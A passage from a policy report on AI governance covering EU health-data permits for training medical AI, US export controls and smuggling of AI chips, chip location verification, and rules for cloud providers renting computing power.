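7. The company publishes its results within 18 months of finishing the work. The patients' records must disappear from the secure environment within six months of the permit's expiry.

A permit can last up to ten years and can be extended once, by up to ten more. The law limits how long each stage before training may take.

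| Stage | Ordinary limit | Limit with extensions |
|---|---|---|
| The access body decides | 3 months | 6 months |
| The hospitals supply the data | 3 months | 6 months |
| The access body makes the data available | 2 months | Longer if the body says so |
| Total | 8 months | At least 14 months |

The first limit starts only when the application is complete, so a company that leaves something out waits longer. An eight-month wait may suit a university with a five-year grant, but a start-up with enough money for one year would need another source of data in the meantime.

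Finland has run a similar system since 2020. Its permit authority, Findata, handles requests for health and social data held by several organisations and offers researchers its own secure environment. Finnish law also sets deadlines, yet researchers complained about delays and costs, especially in the early years. The EHDS deadlines are therefore a poor guide to how long companies will wait, particularly where a new authority has few staff. Access bodies will have to publish the average number of days between application and access, which should show which countries are slow.

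Findata is a weaker guide to how many AI companies will apply for EHDS data permits. Finnish law allows the use of individual patients' records for scientific research, but generally gives companies developing products only aggregate statistics. The EHDS counts product development as research, so it may attract many applicants who had little reason to approach Findata.

### Allowed and banned purposes

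| Allowed purpose | Who may apply |
|---|---|
| Protecting public or occupational health | Public bodies |
| Health policymaking and regulation | Public bodies |
| Official health statistics | Public bodies |
| Teaching in health or care | Public or private applicants |
| Scientific research, including product development and the training, testing and evaluation of algorithms | Public or private applicants |
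| Improving care and treatment | Public or private applicants |

Research must contribute to public health or to the quality and safety of care, and aim to benefit people such as patients and health workers. *D5.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on minimum categories and limitations* (Andacheh, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2026) is non-binding guidance from experts at national health agencies. It treats AI development as research if the work is scientifically rigorous and relevant to public health. Applicants based outside the EU qualify only if their country joins the system or gives EU applicants comparable access, although a foreign company's European subsidiary could probably apply.

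The law specifically prohibits using the data to

- make decisions that harm a person or group on the basis of their health data;
- discriminate in job offers, insurance, loans or the sale of goods and services;
- advertise or market products;
- develop harmful products, such as tobacco, weapons or anything designed to be addictive;
- do anything that conflicts with national ethical rules.

Andacheh and colleagues point out that the list of allowed purposes is complete and the list of bans is not. An access body should therefore refuse a use that appears on neither list.

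### Opting out, fees and fines

Patients can opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and can reverse the decision later. An opt-out affects only permits granted after it. If a patient opts out a week after the Danish company gets its permit, the company can still train on that patient's X-rays. An opt-out has no effect if the hospital can no longer tell whose records are whose. Governments may allow public health bodies, and organisations working for them, to use the records of people who have opted out. A company developing its own product could not rely on this exception.

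Fees must be in proportion to the cost of providing the data, which can include the costs of the hospital that supplies it. The hospital therefore can't demand a share of the profits from a model trained on data it supplies under a permit. Applicants get an estimate before the permit is issued and can withdraw, paying only the costs so far. Countries can charge universities, public bodies and very small companies less.

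The largest fines are for using the data for a banned purpose, taking personal data out of the secure environment, trying to identify patients, or disobeying an enforcement order. The maximum is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €5 billion could owe up to €200 million. Using the data outside the terms of the permit can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of turnover. An access body can also revoke a permit and exclude a company from the system for up to five years. Hospitals and other holders that obstruct access or miss deadlines can be fined for each day of delay.

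### The timetable and the work done in 2026

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | The regulation enters into force |
| 26 March 2027 | Deadline for nine key implementing acts and for countries to name their authorities |
| 26 March 2029 | Product rules begin for summaries, prescriptions and dispensations; permits begin for most data |
| 26 March 2031 | Product rules extend to images, test results and discharge reports; permits extend to genetic, clinical trial and some other data |
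| 26 March 2035 | Countries outside the EU can join the permit network |

Systems that hospitals build for themselves, or that vendors provide as an online service, have until 2031 to meet the product rules.

The regulation leaves most technical detail to implementing acts, which the Commission adopts after consulting a committee of national representatives. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/771 of 7 April 2026* (European Commission, 2026) set up the EHDS Board, through which national authorities coordinate. By mid-October the Commission had published the first three technical acts, according to *EHDS*, an article in the Dutch trade publication ICT&health. They cover the exchange of records between countries, the identification of patients and staff, and the description of datasets. *EU sets digital ID rules for cross-border health data exchange* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that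 the identification rules rely on the EU's digital identity wallets from 2027. In November, *Un paso más hacia la historia clínica única* (Redacción Médica, 2026) described another measure, meant to let people see and download their records in a standard form.

The consultation on dataset descriptions opened on 14 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened consultation on draft implementing regulation on minimum metadata elements* (2026), so that act took about six months from public draft to publication. The Commission published a draft on HealthData@EU, the network linking access bodies, on 1 September, according to Europalov's *(Under forberedelse) Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU* (2026). At the same pace, the final act would be ready just before the March 2027 deadline. The draft includes a system for access bodies to tell one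 another about enforcement, so a company excluded in one country could not easily start again in another.

The act on secure environments, due by the same deadline, matters most for AI training because it will set the security requirements and the tools available to users. If the environments have too few chips, companies could train only small models in them. The guidelines from TEHDAS2, the EU-funded project that produced the guidance by Andacheh and colleagues, include technical specifications for these environments, according to EP PerMed, a European research partnership on personalised medicine.

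The permit system should be harder to repeal than ONC's disclosure rule, since repealing it would take a new EU law. Delay is more likely than repeal, because the Commission must report every year on whether the timetable is still feasible, and many countries have to build an authority, a data catalogue and a secure environment almost from nothing.

### Objections and replies

Brainlab's *Opinion on the Proposal for a Regulation*, a medical technology company's response to the Commission's 2022 draft, accepted the aim of reusing health data but argued that the draft fell short of its ambitious title. Companies also had reason to worry about trade secrets, because makers of medical devices and health apps must share data too, and a rival could request it. Under the final law, companies can identify the parts of their data that need protection, and the access body must refuse access if it cannot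 deal with a serious risk to trade secrets. This is a reasonable compromise, though the access body decides which risks are serious and may know much less about the market than the company does.

In a joint opinion on the Commission's 2022 draft, the EU's data protection authorities recommended leaving out data from wellness apps, such as sleep trackers. Lawmakers kept these data in but let countries add stricter safeguards for them, as they can for genetic data. Lawmakers also added a right to opt out of secondary use.

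Some privacy campaigners wanted the EHDS to require patients' consent before their data is used. People who have never heard of the EHDS will not opt out of it, so their silence is weak evidence of agreement. The best argument for an opt-out is that people who volunteer tend to differ from those who don't, and a model trained only on volunteers might work badly for everyone else. That argument is sound for medical AI, but an opt-out makes governments responsible for telling people about their choice, and they can decide how under the law.

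Supporters of the EHDS expect large economic benefits. The European Observatory on Health Systems and Policies' *The European Health Data Space moves European competitiveness from myth to market* predicts that it could help make Europe a global leader in health data and support innovation in AI for decades. But the first permits are more than two years away, and European AI companies may lack money or computing power more than data.

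### Whether a permit can govern the finished model

A permit gives the access body close control over the company's work until the model leaves the secure environment. The check at the exit is about privacy, because some models memorise parts of their training data and can reproduce them. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must judge each case. An access body will therefore need staff who can try to extract patients' data from a model, which is much harder than checking a table of statistics. The company can't take the model out until these staff are satisfied, and if their checks are too lax, patients' data could spread with every copy.

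A model can pass this check and still be bad at finding cancer. The access body considers the company's plans and qualifications before training, but the law does not require it to test the trained model.

The bans on harmful uses also lose much of their force. Suppose the Danish company sells its model to an insurer, which runs it on its own customers' X-rays and raises premiums for those with suspicious results. The company could not have obtained a permit to train a model for that purpose. But the bans apply to data "obtained via a data permit", and the insurer got its X-rays some other way. Insurance, privacy and AI laws may restrict this, but the EHDS probably doesn't.

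An access body could try to close this gap, because a permit may include "any specific conditions". It could forbid the company to sell the model to insurers, or require it to put the same restriction in every sales contract. The company might argue that the body's powers cover patients' data, not a model that contains none. No court has yet ruled on this. Even if such conditions are lawful, the body has no direct power over a buyer that never applied for a permit. Exclusion from the system would deter a company that needs fresh data every year much more than one that needs a single dataset.

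### Training on data from elsewhere

Developers can avoid the permit system by using American records, public research datasets or data they already hold lawfully. Medical device law and the AI Act apply to a product sold in Europe wherever its training data came from, so they cover far more of the market than the permits do. If access bodies set much stricter conditions than those elsewhere, some developers will use foreign data instead, and European patients may get models trained mostly on data from other populations.

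Permits could have more influence over testing. The accuracy of Epic's sepsis model varied widely between American hospitals, so a developer that trained a model in Texas has good reason to check it on patients in Spain. The law allows permits for testing algorithms, and accuracy figures for a large group of patients are much easier to make anonymous than a model is. The company would also have to publish the results within 18 months, even if they were poor. If it didn't, the access body could order it to publish and fine it for disobeying. But the EHDS does not require anyone to run these tests, so companies that expect bad results may not apply for a permit.

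## Export licences for AI chips

A company that dislikes the terms of a European data permit can train its model on records from somewhere else, but it would have much more trouble finding another source of advanced AI chips, because only a few companies can make them. Since October 2022 the United States has used this to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies and China's armed forces. Exporters need a licence from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to sell them the most powerful chips, and BIS normally refuses.

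### Why chips are easier to control than data

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than the other things AI needs because it has four properties.

Training a leading AI model is detectable because it takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips uses about 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 chips needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Satellites can usually spot a data centre of that size. But a government could hide one underground, and satellite images can't show whether a data centre's chips are training a model or doing something else.

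Compute is also excludable, which means that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. But anyone can copy data and algorithms once they are public. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

The third property is that officials can measure compute. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to tell the government about training runs of more than 10^26 operations. A company with 10,000 H100s would reach that threshold in:

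10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 10^15) = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

Real training runs take longer, because chips spend some of their time waiting for data. Still, an official who knows how many chips a company has can estimate the largest model it could train in a year, while no one can make a similar calculation from the talent of its engineers.

Finally, the supply chain is concentrated, with one or a few companies dominating several of its steps. Sastry and colleagues rate compute against the other inputs and the trained model as follows. The ratings are their judgements, not measurements.

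| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The argument is much stronger for building models than for using them, because running one copy of a finished model may take only a few dozen chips.

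### What governments could do with this control

Sastry and colleagues propose three uses. The first is visibility, or knowing who is building what. For example, governments could keep an international register of AI chips or require cloud companies to report very large training runs.

A government could also use compute to influence which AI gets built, by giving chips to public researchers or to projects that defend against misuse. The United States and Britain already have programmes that give academics access to AI computing. The third use is enforcement. Chips could be built to connect to only a limited number of others, which would make them useless for very large training runs, or several parties could have to consent before a risky run starts.

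Sastry and colleagues acknowledge several dangers and limits. Monitoring could invade privacy and expose trade secrets, and whoever decides who gets chips would have a great deal of power. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, which can make any threshold out of date. Some small, specialised models could be dangerous without using much compute. Restrictions also give buyers a reason to smuggle chips and rival countries a reason to build their own supply chains. Sastry and colleagues therefore recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, reviewing the list of controlled chips regularly, and using these controls only for risks serious enough to justify acting before any harm occurs.

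### From the lithography machine to the buyer

US export licences rely most on the fourth property. The market shares in the table come from Sastry and colleagues and date from 2020 to 2023.

| Step | Who dominates it | How US rules reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon | ASML of the Netherlands, the only maker of the most advanced type | Controls on chipmaking equipment and software for China; the Dutch government controls ASML's own exports |
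| Manufacture | TSMC of Taiwan, with about 90% of contract manufacturing of the most advanced chips | Licences for chips made abroad with American technology |
| Design | Nvidia, with over 90% of the market for data-centre AI chips | Licences for sales to restricted countries and companies |
| Purchase | Cloud companies and AI developers | Licences that depend on where the buyer has its headquarters, and for some later transfers |

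Nvidia is an American company, but TSMC makes its chips in Taiwan, and a distributor might sell them in Malaysia. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can regulate that sale because its "foreign direct product" rule applies US export controls to foreign goods made with certain American technology or software. The underlying statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, punishes deliberate violations with up to 20 years in prison.

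This makes Nvidia a gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense, and it raises Tuch's worry about gatekeepers who earn money from the people they are supposed to watch. When BIS began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and orders, and its rival AMD up to about $800 million (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China*, 2025).

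### How the rules changed from 2022 to 2026

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts sales to China of the chips most useful for AI, and of advanced chipmaking equipment and software |
| October 2023 | BIS tightens the limits; from November, companies with headquarters in China need a licence wherever they are located |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world that also covers some trained models |
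| April 2025 | Licences become necessary for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia sells in China; BIS starts granting them in August |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | BIS agrees to consider sales to China of the H200, a much stronger chip, case by case |
| November 2026 | BIS repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, requires licences for five more countries, and restricts data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies |

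The controls have lasted through two administrations with very different views on AI, but the details change often. The H200 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026), took effect on the day of publication because the law exempts export controls from the usual public consultation. BIS can also undo a rule quickly. In September 2025 it extended its blacklist to companies owned by firms already on it, and six weeks later it suspended the change until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

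Frequent changes also confuse the people who have to comply. The AI Diffusion Rule had absorbed the 2023 requirement for Chinese companies' overseas branches, so when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied. BIS took a year to confirm that it did, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

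The five countries in the November 2026 rule are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. BIS added them because buyers there might pass chips on to China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Buyers with American headquarters don't need the new licence, but the exporter has to report the sale.

### The terms for selling to China

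BIS uses two measurements to decide which chips it will consider for China. One is total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

990 × 16 = about 15,800

The limit is 21,000, so the H200 qualifies. A chip from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, scores about 36,000 and does not. The other measurement is how fast the chip can move data in and out of its memory, which often determines how quickly it can run a large model.

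A seller of a chip below both limits still has to meet several conditions.

- Sales to China must not delay American customers' orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise make equal or better chips for them.
- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau can't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.
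- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the seller says.

The laboratory chooses the sample and can't have a financial interest in the sale, so its test is harder to cheat on than the health-records test that eClinicalWorks allegedly prepared for. But the laboratory checks only the chips. The buyer does its screening in China, where American officials can inspect little without the Chinese government's agreement.

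President Trump allowed the sales in return for a 25% fee to the US government, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*. Newsday reported that a group of Democratic senators objected that the chips could help China's military and its hackers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The 50% cap would allow three million only if American customers had received six million H200s, and many of those customers were already moving to Blackwell.

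Few H200s seem likely to reach China legally for now. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia has stopped selling the licensed chips and has told investors not to expect revenue from China. Nvidia still made $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter from less advanced chips.

### The chip bills in Congress

By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress had not yet voted on the final text.

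The AI OVERWATCH Act would write the ban on Blackwell-class sales to China into law for 18 months, and Senator Jim Banks's office (2026) presents it as support for President Trump's own policy. During those 18 months, the ban would be harder to reverse because a president could not lift it with a new BIS rule. For other advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to make certain certifications and notify Congress at least 30 days before approving a licence, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill.

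The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment from the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron, and give their governments 150 days to align their own controls with American ones. Negotiators replaced an earlier ban on servicing machines already in China with a requirement to get American permission. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, so the Dutch government has a good reason to resist.

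The third bill, the Chip Security Act, would require exporters to track chips after they leave the United States. China objected to all three bills in July, calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### Far fewer chips, but models that are catching up

The Chinese company Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia. Even if it increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. China's demand for computing power is also growing quickly, so the Council expects its shortage to get worse.

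Yet Chinese models have been catching up with American ones. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) described them as narrowing the difference on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, and predicted that they would probably match American models that year.

A country can be short of chips and still build a leading model, because training one may take only part of its computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that one country has 100 units of computing power, another has 10, and training a leading model takes 5. After each country trains one, the first has 95 units left for running experiments and serving customers, and the second has 5. The first can therefore do 19 times as much with a model of about the same quality. RAND made a similar argument, that the American lead in total computing power mattered more than a tie on benchmarks.

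Chinese developers can also train good models with less compute. Better algorithms reach the same performance with fewer operations, and researchers publish many of them. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This saves much of the work of learning how to produce good answers, and it requires access to the stronger model but not to its owner's chips. Distillation helps a follower more than a leader, since the leader has no stronger model to learn from.

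Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models, reports in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that Chinese chips already run some popular models and are beginning to train others. But in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the research group Epoch AI describes the software for these chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them.

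The bigger problem is quantity. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, a fast type that is in short supply in China. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei and will get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Multiplying the two gives Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's:

(1 ÷ 11) × (1 ÷ 9) = about 1%

If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would have about as much memory as Nvidia, but its output would still be only 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei is working on chips that stack circuits vertically to get round its outdated manufacturing, but its first AI chip to use this method is not due until 2030.

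These projections help answer an old criticism of the controls, that they push China to become self-sufficient sooner. Sastry and colleagues report that this worry grew in 2023, when a Huawei phone appeared with a more advanced Chinese-made chip than many had expected. They also report the reply that China had been working towards independence long before 2022. The controls have probably strengthened that effort, but if Epoch AI is right, China will still depend heavily on foreign chips in 2028.

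The evidence therefore suggests that the controls have restricted how much AI China can run much more than how good its best models are. Nobody can say exactly how much of the shortage the licences caused, because nobody knows how many chips China would have had without them. The controls have so far failed to keep Chinese models years behind, if that was the goal. They have probably helped limit how widely Chinese companies and the army can use such models, though less than they would have without smuggling.

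### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses criminal indictments and investigative reporting to estimate how many chips smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. It counts them in "H100-equivalents", where a chip half as powerful as an H100 counts as half. The cases it found add up to nearly 300,000, roughly a quarter of the computing power that China obtained by buying legally or making its own chips, which implies that those sources supplied about 1.2 million. Because police and journalists miss many cases, Epoch AI also estimated the true total. The last column below shows what share of all China's computing power each figure would represent.

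| Estimate | Smuggled H100-equivalents | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 290,000 | about 19% |
| Median | 660,000 | about 35% |
| High | 1.6 million | about 57% |

Smuggling on this scale would help explain how Chinese companies kept up. The range is wide because nobody can count smuggled chips directly, but even the low figure is too large to come from a few small shipments.

C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, reports that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China through university purchases and through companies in Southeast Asia. It also traces the ownership of one importer that handled $4.6 billion worth of chips. Faisal reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China.

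Smugglers have also exploited the manufacturing stage. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Huawei allegedly used front companies to order more than two million chips from TSMC. TSMC apparently didn't know whose chips it was making, so no one had to smuggle finished Nvidia products. BIS now presumes that certain advanced chips from an unapproved designer are restricted AI chips unless the manufacturer can show otherwise, and the November 2026 rule left manufacturers fewer ways to show it.

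A licence is easy to check when a chip leaves the factory and much harder to check two or three sales later. The first buyer may be a real company with a data centre in a permitted country, and its paperwork will look the same whether it keeps the chips or resells them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is too small to visit every warehouse.

### Checking a chip's location

Some researchers want chips to report their own location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains one popular method, which relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

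1. A trusted "landmark" server in Singapore sends the chip a signal.
2. The chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.

Light travels about 300 km in a thousandth of a second, and the signal has to go there and back. If the reply arrives after four thousandths of a second, the chip can be at most 600 km away:

(300 × 4) ÷ 2 = 600 km

Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. If the reply takes 15 milliseconds, the maximum distance is 2,250 km, and the chip could be in China or in Malaysia on a slow connection. The method can prove that a chip is close, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is far away. A dishonest owner can delay the reply but can't speed it up, unless someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to answer from a nearby machine.

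Researchers have demonstrated location verification on Nvidia's H100. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Nvidia could add it with a software update, and fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide. Fairly rough accuracy may be enough. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a proposal from the think tank IAPS, separates confirming a chip's exact position, which still has unsolved problems, from confirming that the chip isn't in a banned country. IAPS thinks the second is probably worth adding as soon as possible.

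*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that the tool covers about 100,000 chips and that Nvidia gave no starting date for the requirement. It adds that, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, such location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not always Malaysia from Singapore.

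The software will work best on companies that intend to obey the export rules. A smuggler can keep the chips off the internet, and then the only warning is that they have stopped replying. An inspector would still have to find out whether the owner had sold, scrapped or unplugged them. But if every exported chip had to check in regularly, investigators would at least know which buyers to visit first.

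Nvidia has objected strongly to some controls of this kind, saying in August 2025 that its chips should have no "kill switches" or backdoors because hackers would find them too (*Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, Export Compliance Daily, 2025). This is a good argument against chips that a government can turn off remotely, an enforcement idea that Sastry and colleagues discuss, because a hostile state that found the switch could shut down American hospitals and banks.

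The argument is much weaker against a location check, which reads a chip's reply without changing anything on the chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* notes that the bill forbids interpreting it to require a kill switch or a feature that disables a chip outside a set area. Some foreign buyers may still not want chips that report to an American company, and they could buy from Huawei instead once it has enough to sell. A location check also can't reveal that someone in China is using a chip in Malaysia over the internet.

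### What a licence doesn't ask

Chip licences work well for one purpose, deciding who gets computing power. BIS asks how fast the chip is, who is buying it, whether the buyer has links to a foreign military, and how the buyer will keep others from using it. BIS doesn't ask whether the buyer's AI will be accurate, fair or safe. A licensed company could use its H200s to train a sepsis alert that misses two-thirds of cases, as the first version of Epic's alert did, without breaking any condition of the licence.

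BIS could in theory demand safety tests as a condition of sale, since it already imposes conditions on who may use the chips. But it would have to check the results in other countries, where it struggles even to confirm that the chips haven't been moved. It also has no say over a Chinese developer that trains on Huawei's chips. Most of the companies that train the most capable models are American, and they don't need an export licence to buy chips for data centres in the United States.

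## Cloud and data-centre rules for AI developers

Export licences restrict who may own advanced chips, but companies can also rent them. Until November 2026, a Chinese developer could generally train a model over the internet on Nvidia chips in Malaysia that it could not have bought, and the company running the data centre was best placed to notice. Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, resemble vendors of health records software in that each serves many customers, so a condition on one provider can reach all the AI developers that use it.

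### Four jobs for a cloud provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) sets out four roles that governments could ask cloud providers to take on. It focuses on frontier AI, the most capable models, whose developers need thousands of chips at once.

| Role | What the provider would do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect its data centres and its customers' models | Stop hackers from copying a developer's trained model |
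| Record keeper | Keep records of who uses large amounts of computing power | Log that a customer rented 20,000 chips for three months |
| Verifier | Check who customers are and what kind of work they are doing | Compare the size of a training run a developer reported with its bills |
| Enforcer | Limit or refuse service to customers that break the rules | Cut off a developer that trains without a required permit |

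Providers already do much of the first job because customers want it. The last job costs them money because they lose each customer they cut off, which is Tuch's worry about gatekeepers who depend on their clients. A start-up that trains on rented chips could also go bankrupt if its provider wrongly cut it off, so a government would need to decide when providers must refuse service and give customers a way to appeal.

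The scheme also assumes that the provider and the developer are separate companies, but Google trains its models in its own data centres. Amazon and Microsoft sell cloud services, build models themselves and have invested in Anthropic and OpenAI respectively. For much of frontier AI, the provider would be checking itself or a company it partly owns, so a government would have to inspect the provider as well.

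### What a provider can see

Providers don't normally look at a customer's files, but they need some facts to run the service and send the bill.

| Information | Can the provider see it? | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, and hours rented | Yes | The most computing the customer could have done |
| Power use | Usually | How hard the chips were working |
| Volume of traffic between chips | Usually | Whether thousands of chips were working on one task |
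| Volume of traffic to the internet | Usually | Whether many outside users were sending requests |
| Training data, code and the model itself | Usually not, because of contracts and sometimes encryption | What the model learns and what it is for |
| The customer's own customers | Only if someone asks | Whether the customer is renting on behalf of someone else |

Heim and colleagues argue that the kinds of information in the first few rows, which are not confidential, are enough to work out whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much computing it has used. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips steadily busy for weeks and moves huge amounts of data between them. Running a finished model for the public uses small groups of chips, and their activity rises and falls with the time of day where the users are.

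A customer can deliberately make training harder to detect, for example by dividing the work among three providers. Providers could catch this by pooling their records, but that would reveal their business to competitors. Newer training methods also make detection harder. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many practice answers and learns from the ones that score well, so part of the training looks like ordinary use.

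A cloud provider could learn who a customer is and how much computing it uses, but not much about what the customer is building. A hospital's sepsis model and a model that writes computer viruses would look alike in the billing records if they used the same number of chips for the same number of days.

### American rules before November 2026

In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, as banks do. Each company would have written a customer identification programme, made sure that foreign resellers had one too, and certified its programme to the government every year. It would also have reported foreign customers that trained large AI models capable of helping with cyberattacks.

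The proposal relied on President Trump's January 2021 order on foreign hackers who used American cloud services and on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which was the source of the reporting duty. Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule, and BIS seems not to have issued one since. Even under the proposal, a Malaysian company that owned its Nvidia chips and was not reselling an American service would have had no duty to identify its customers. According to Baker McKenzie, customer checks returned in a narrower form in January 2026, as one of the conditions for case-by-case review of H200 sales to China.

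In October 2024 BIS also let data centres abroad apply to become "validated end users", which could receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, applicants had to describe their security and their customers, and accept visits from American officials. This was the closest American counterpart to the certificate for health records software, because applying was voluntary, the government checked applicants first, and approval spared them the slow licensing process.

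The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 made approval much more important by requiring licences worldwide. It created one kind of approval for companies based in the United States and its close allies, and another for companies from most other countries. Companies with the first kind had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the United States and those allies, and no more than 7% in any other country. The baseline security obligations were due to start on 15 January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. Eight months before that date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so no data centre risked a penalty for not meeting them.

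The November 2026 rule formally removed most of the framework, which should restore the 2024 version of the approval. That approval could become valuable again because data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries now generally need licences for new chips.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule leaves much of that view in place and regulates the chips instead. Since 19 November 2026, a seller anywhere in the world has needed a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

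"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure BIS also uses for single chips. An H200 scores about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 chips

For Blackwell chips, rated at about 36,000 each, the limit is roughly 330 chips. A customer could exceed the limit by renting 4% of a data centre with 20,000 H200s.

Several provisions close obvious ways round the limit.

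- Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't divide a Chinese customer's chips between two linked buildings (Morrison Foerster).
- An operator that starts serving Chinese customers after it has bought the chips needs a licence at that point, even if it bought them second-hand.
- Data centres, chip factories and exporters must look into who owns their customers, directly or indirectly.
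- "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller gains little by not asking.

A developer could apparently still stay under the limit by renting 700 H200s from each of five unconnected operators, although it would struggle to train one large model across all five.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews licence applications case by case. Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The United States may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or make it harder for them to buy chips.

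Commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media, are exempt. The exemption is sensible if the aim is to limit military uses, but data-centre operators would find it hard to check whether a customer qualifies. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, runs recommender systems and also builds language models. An operator hosting ByteDance can see how many chips it uses but normally can't see which of the two they are used for.

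The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before. White House backing may protect the rule from lobbying for now, but the president could withdraw it without Congress.

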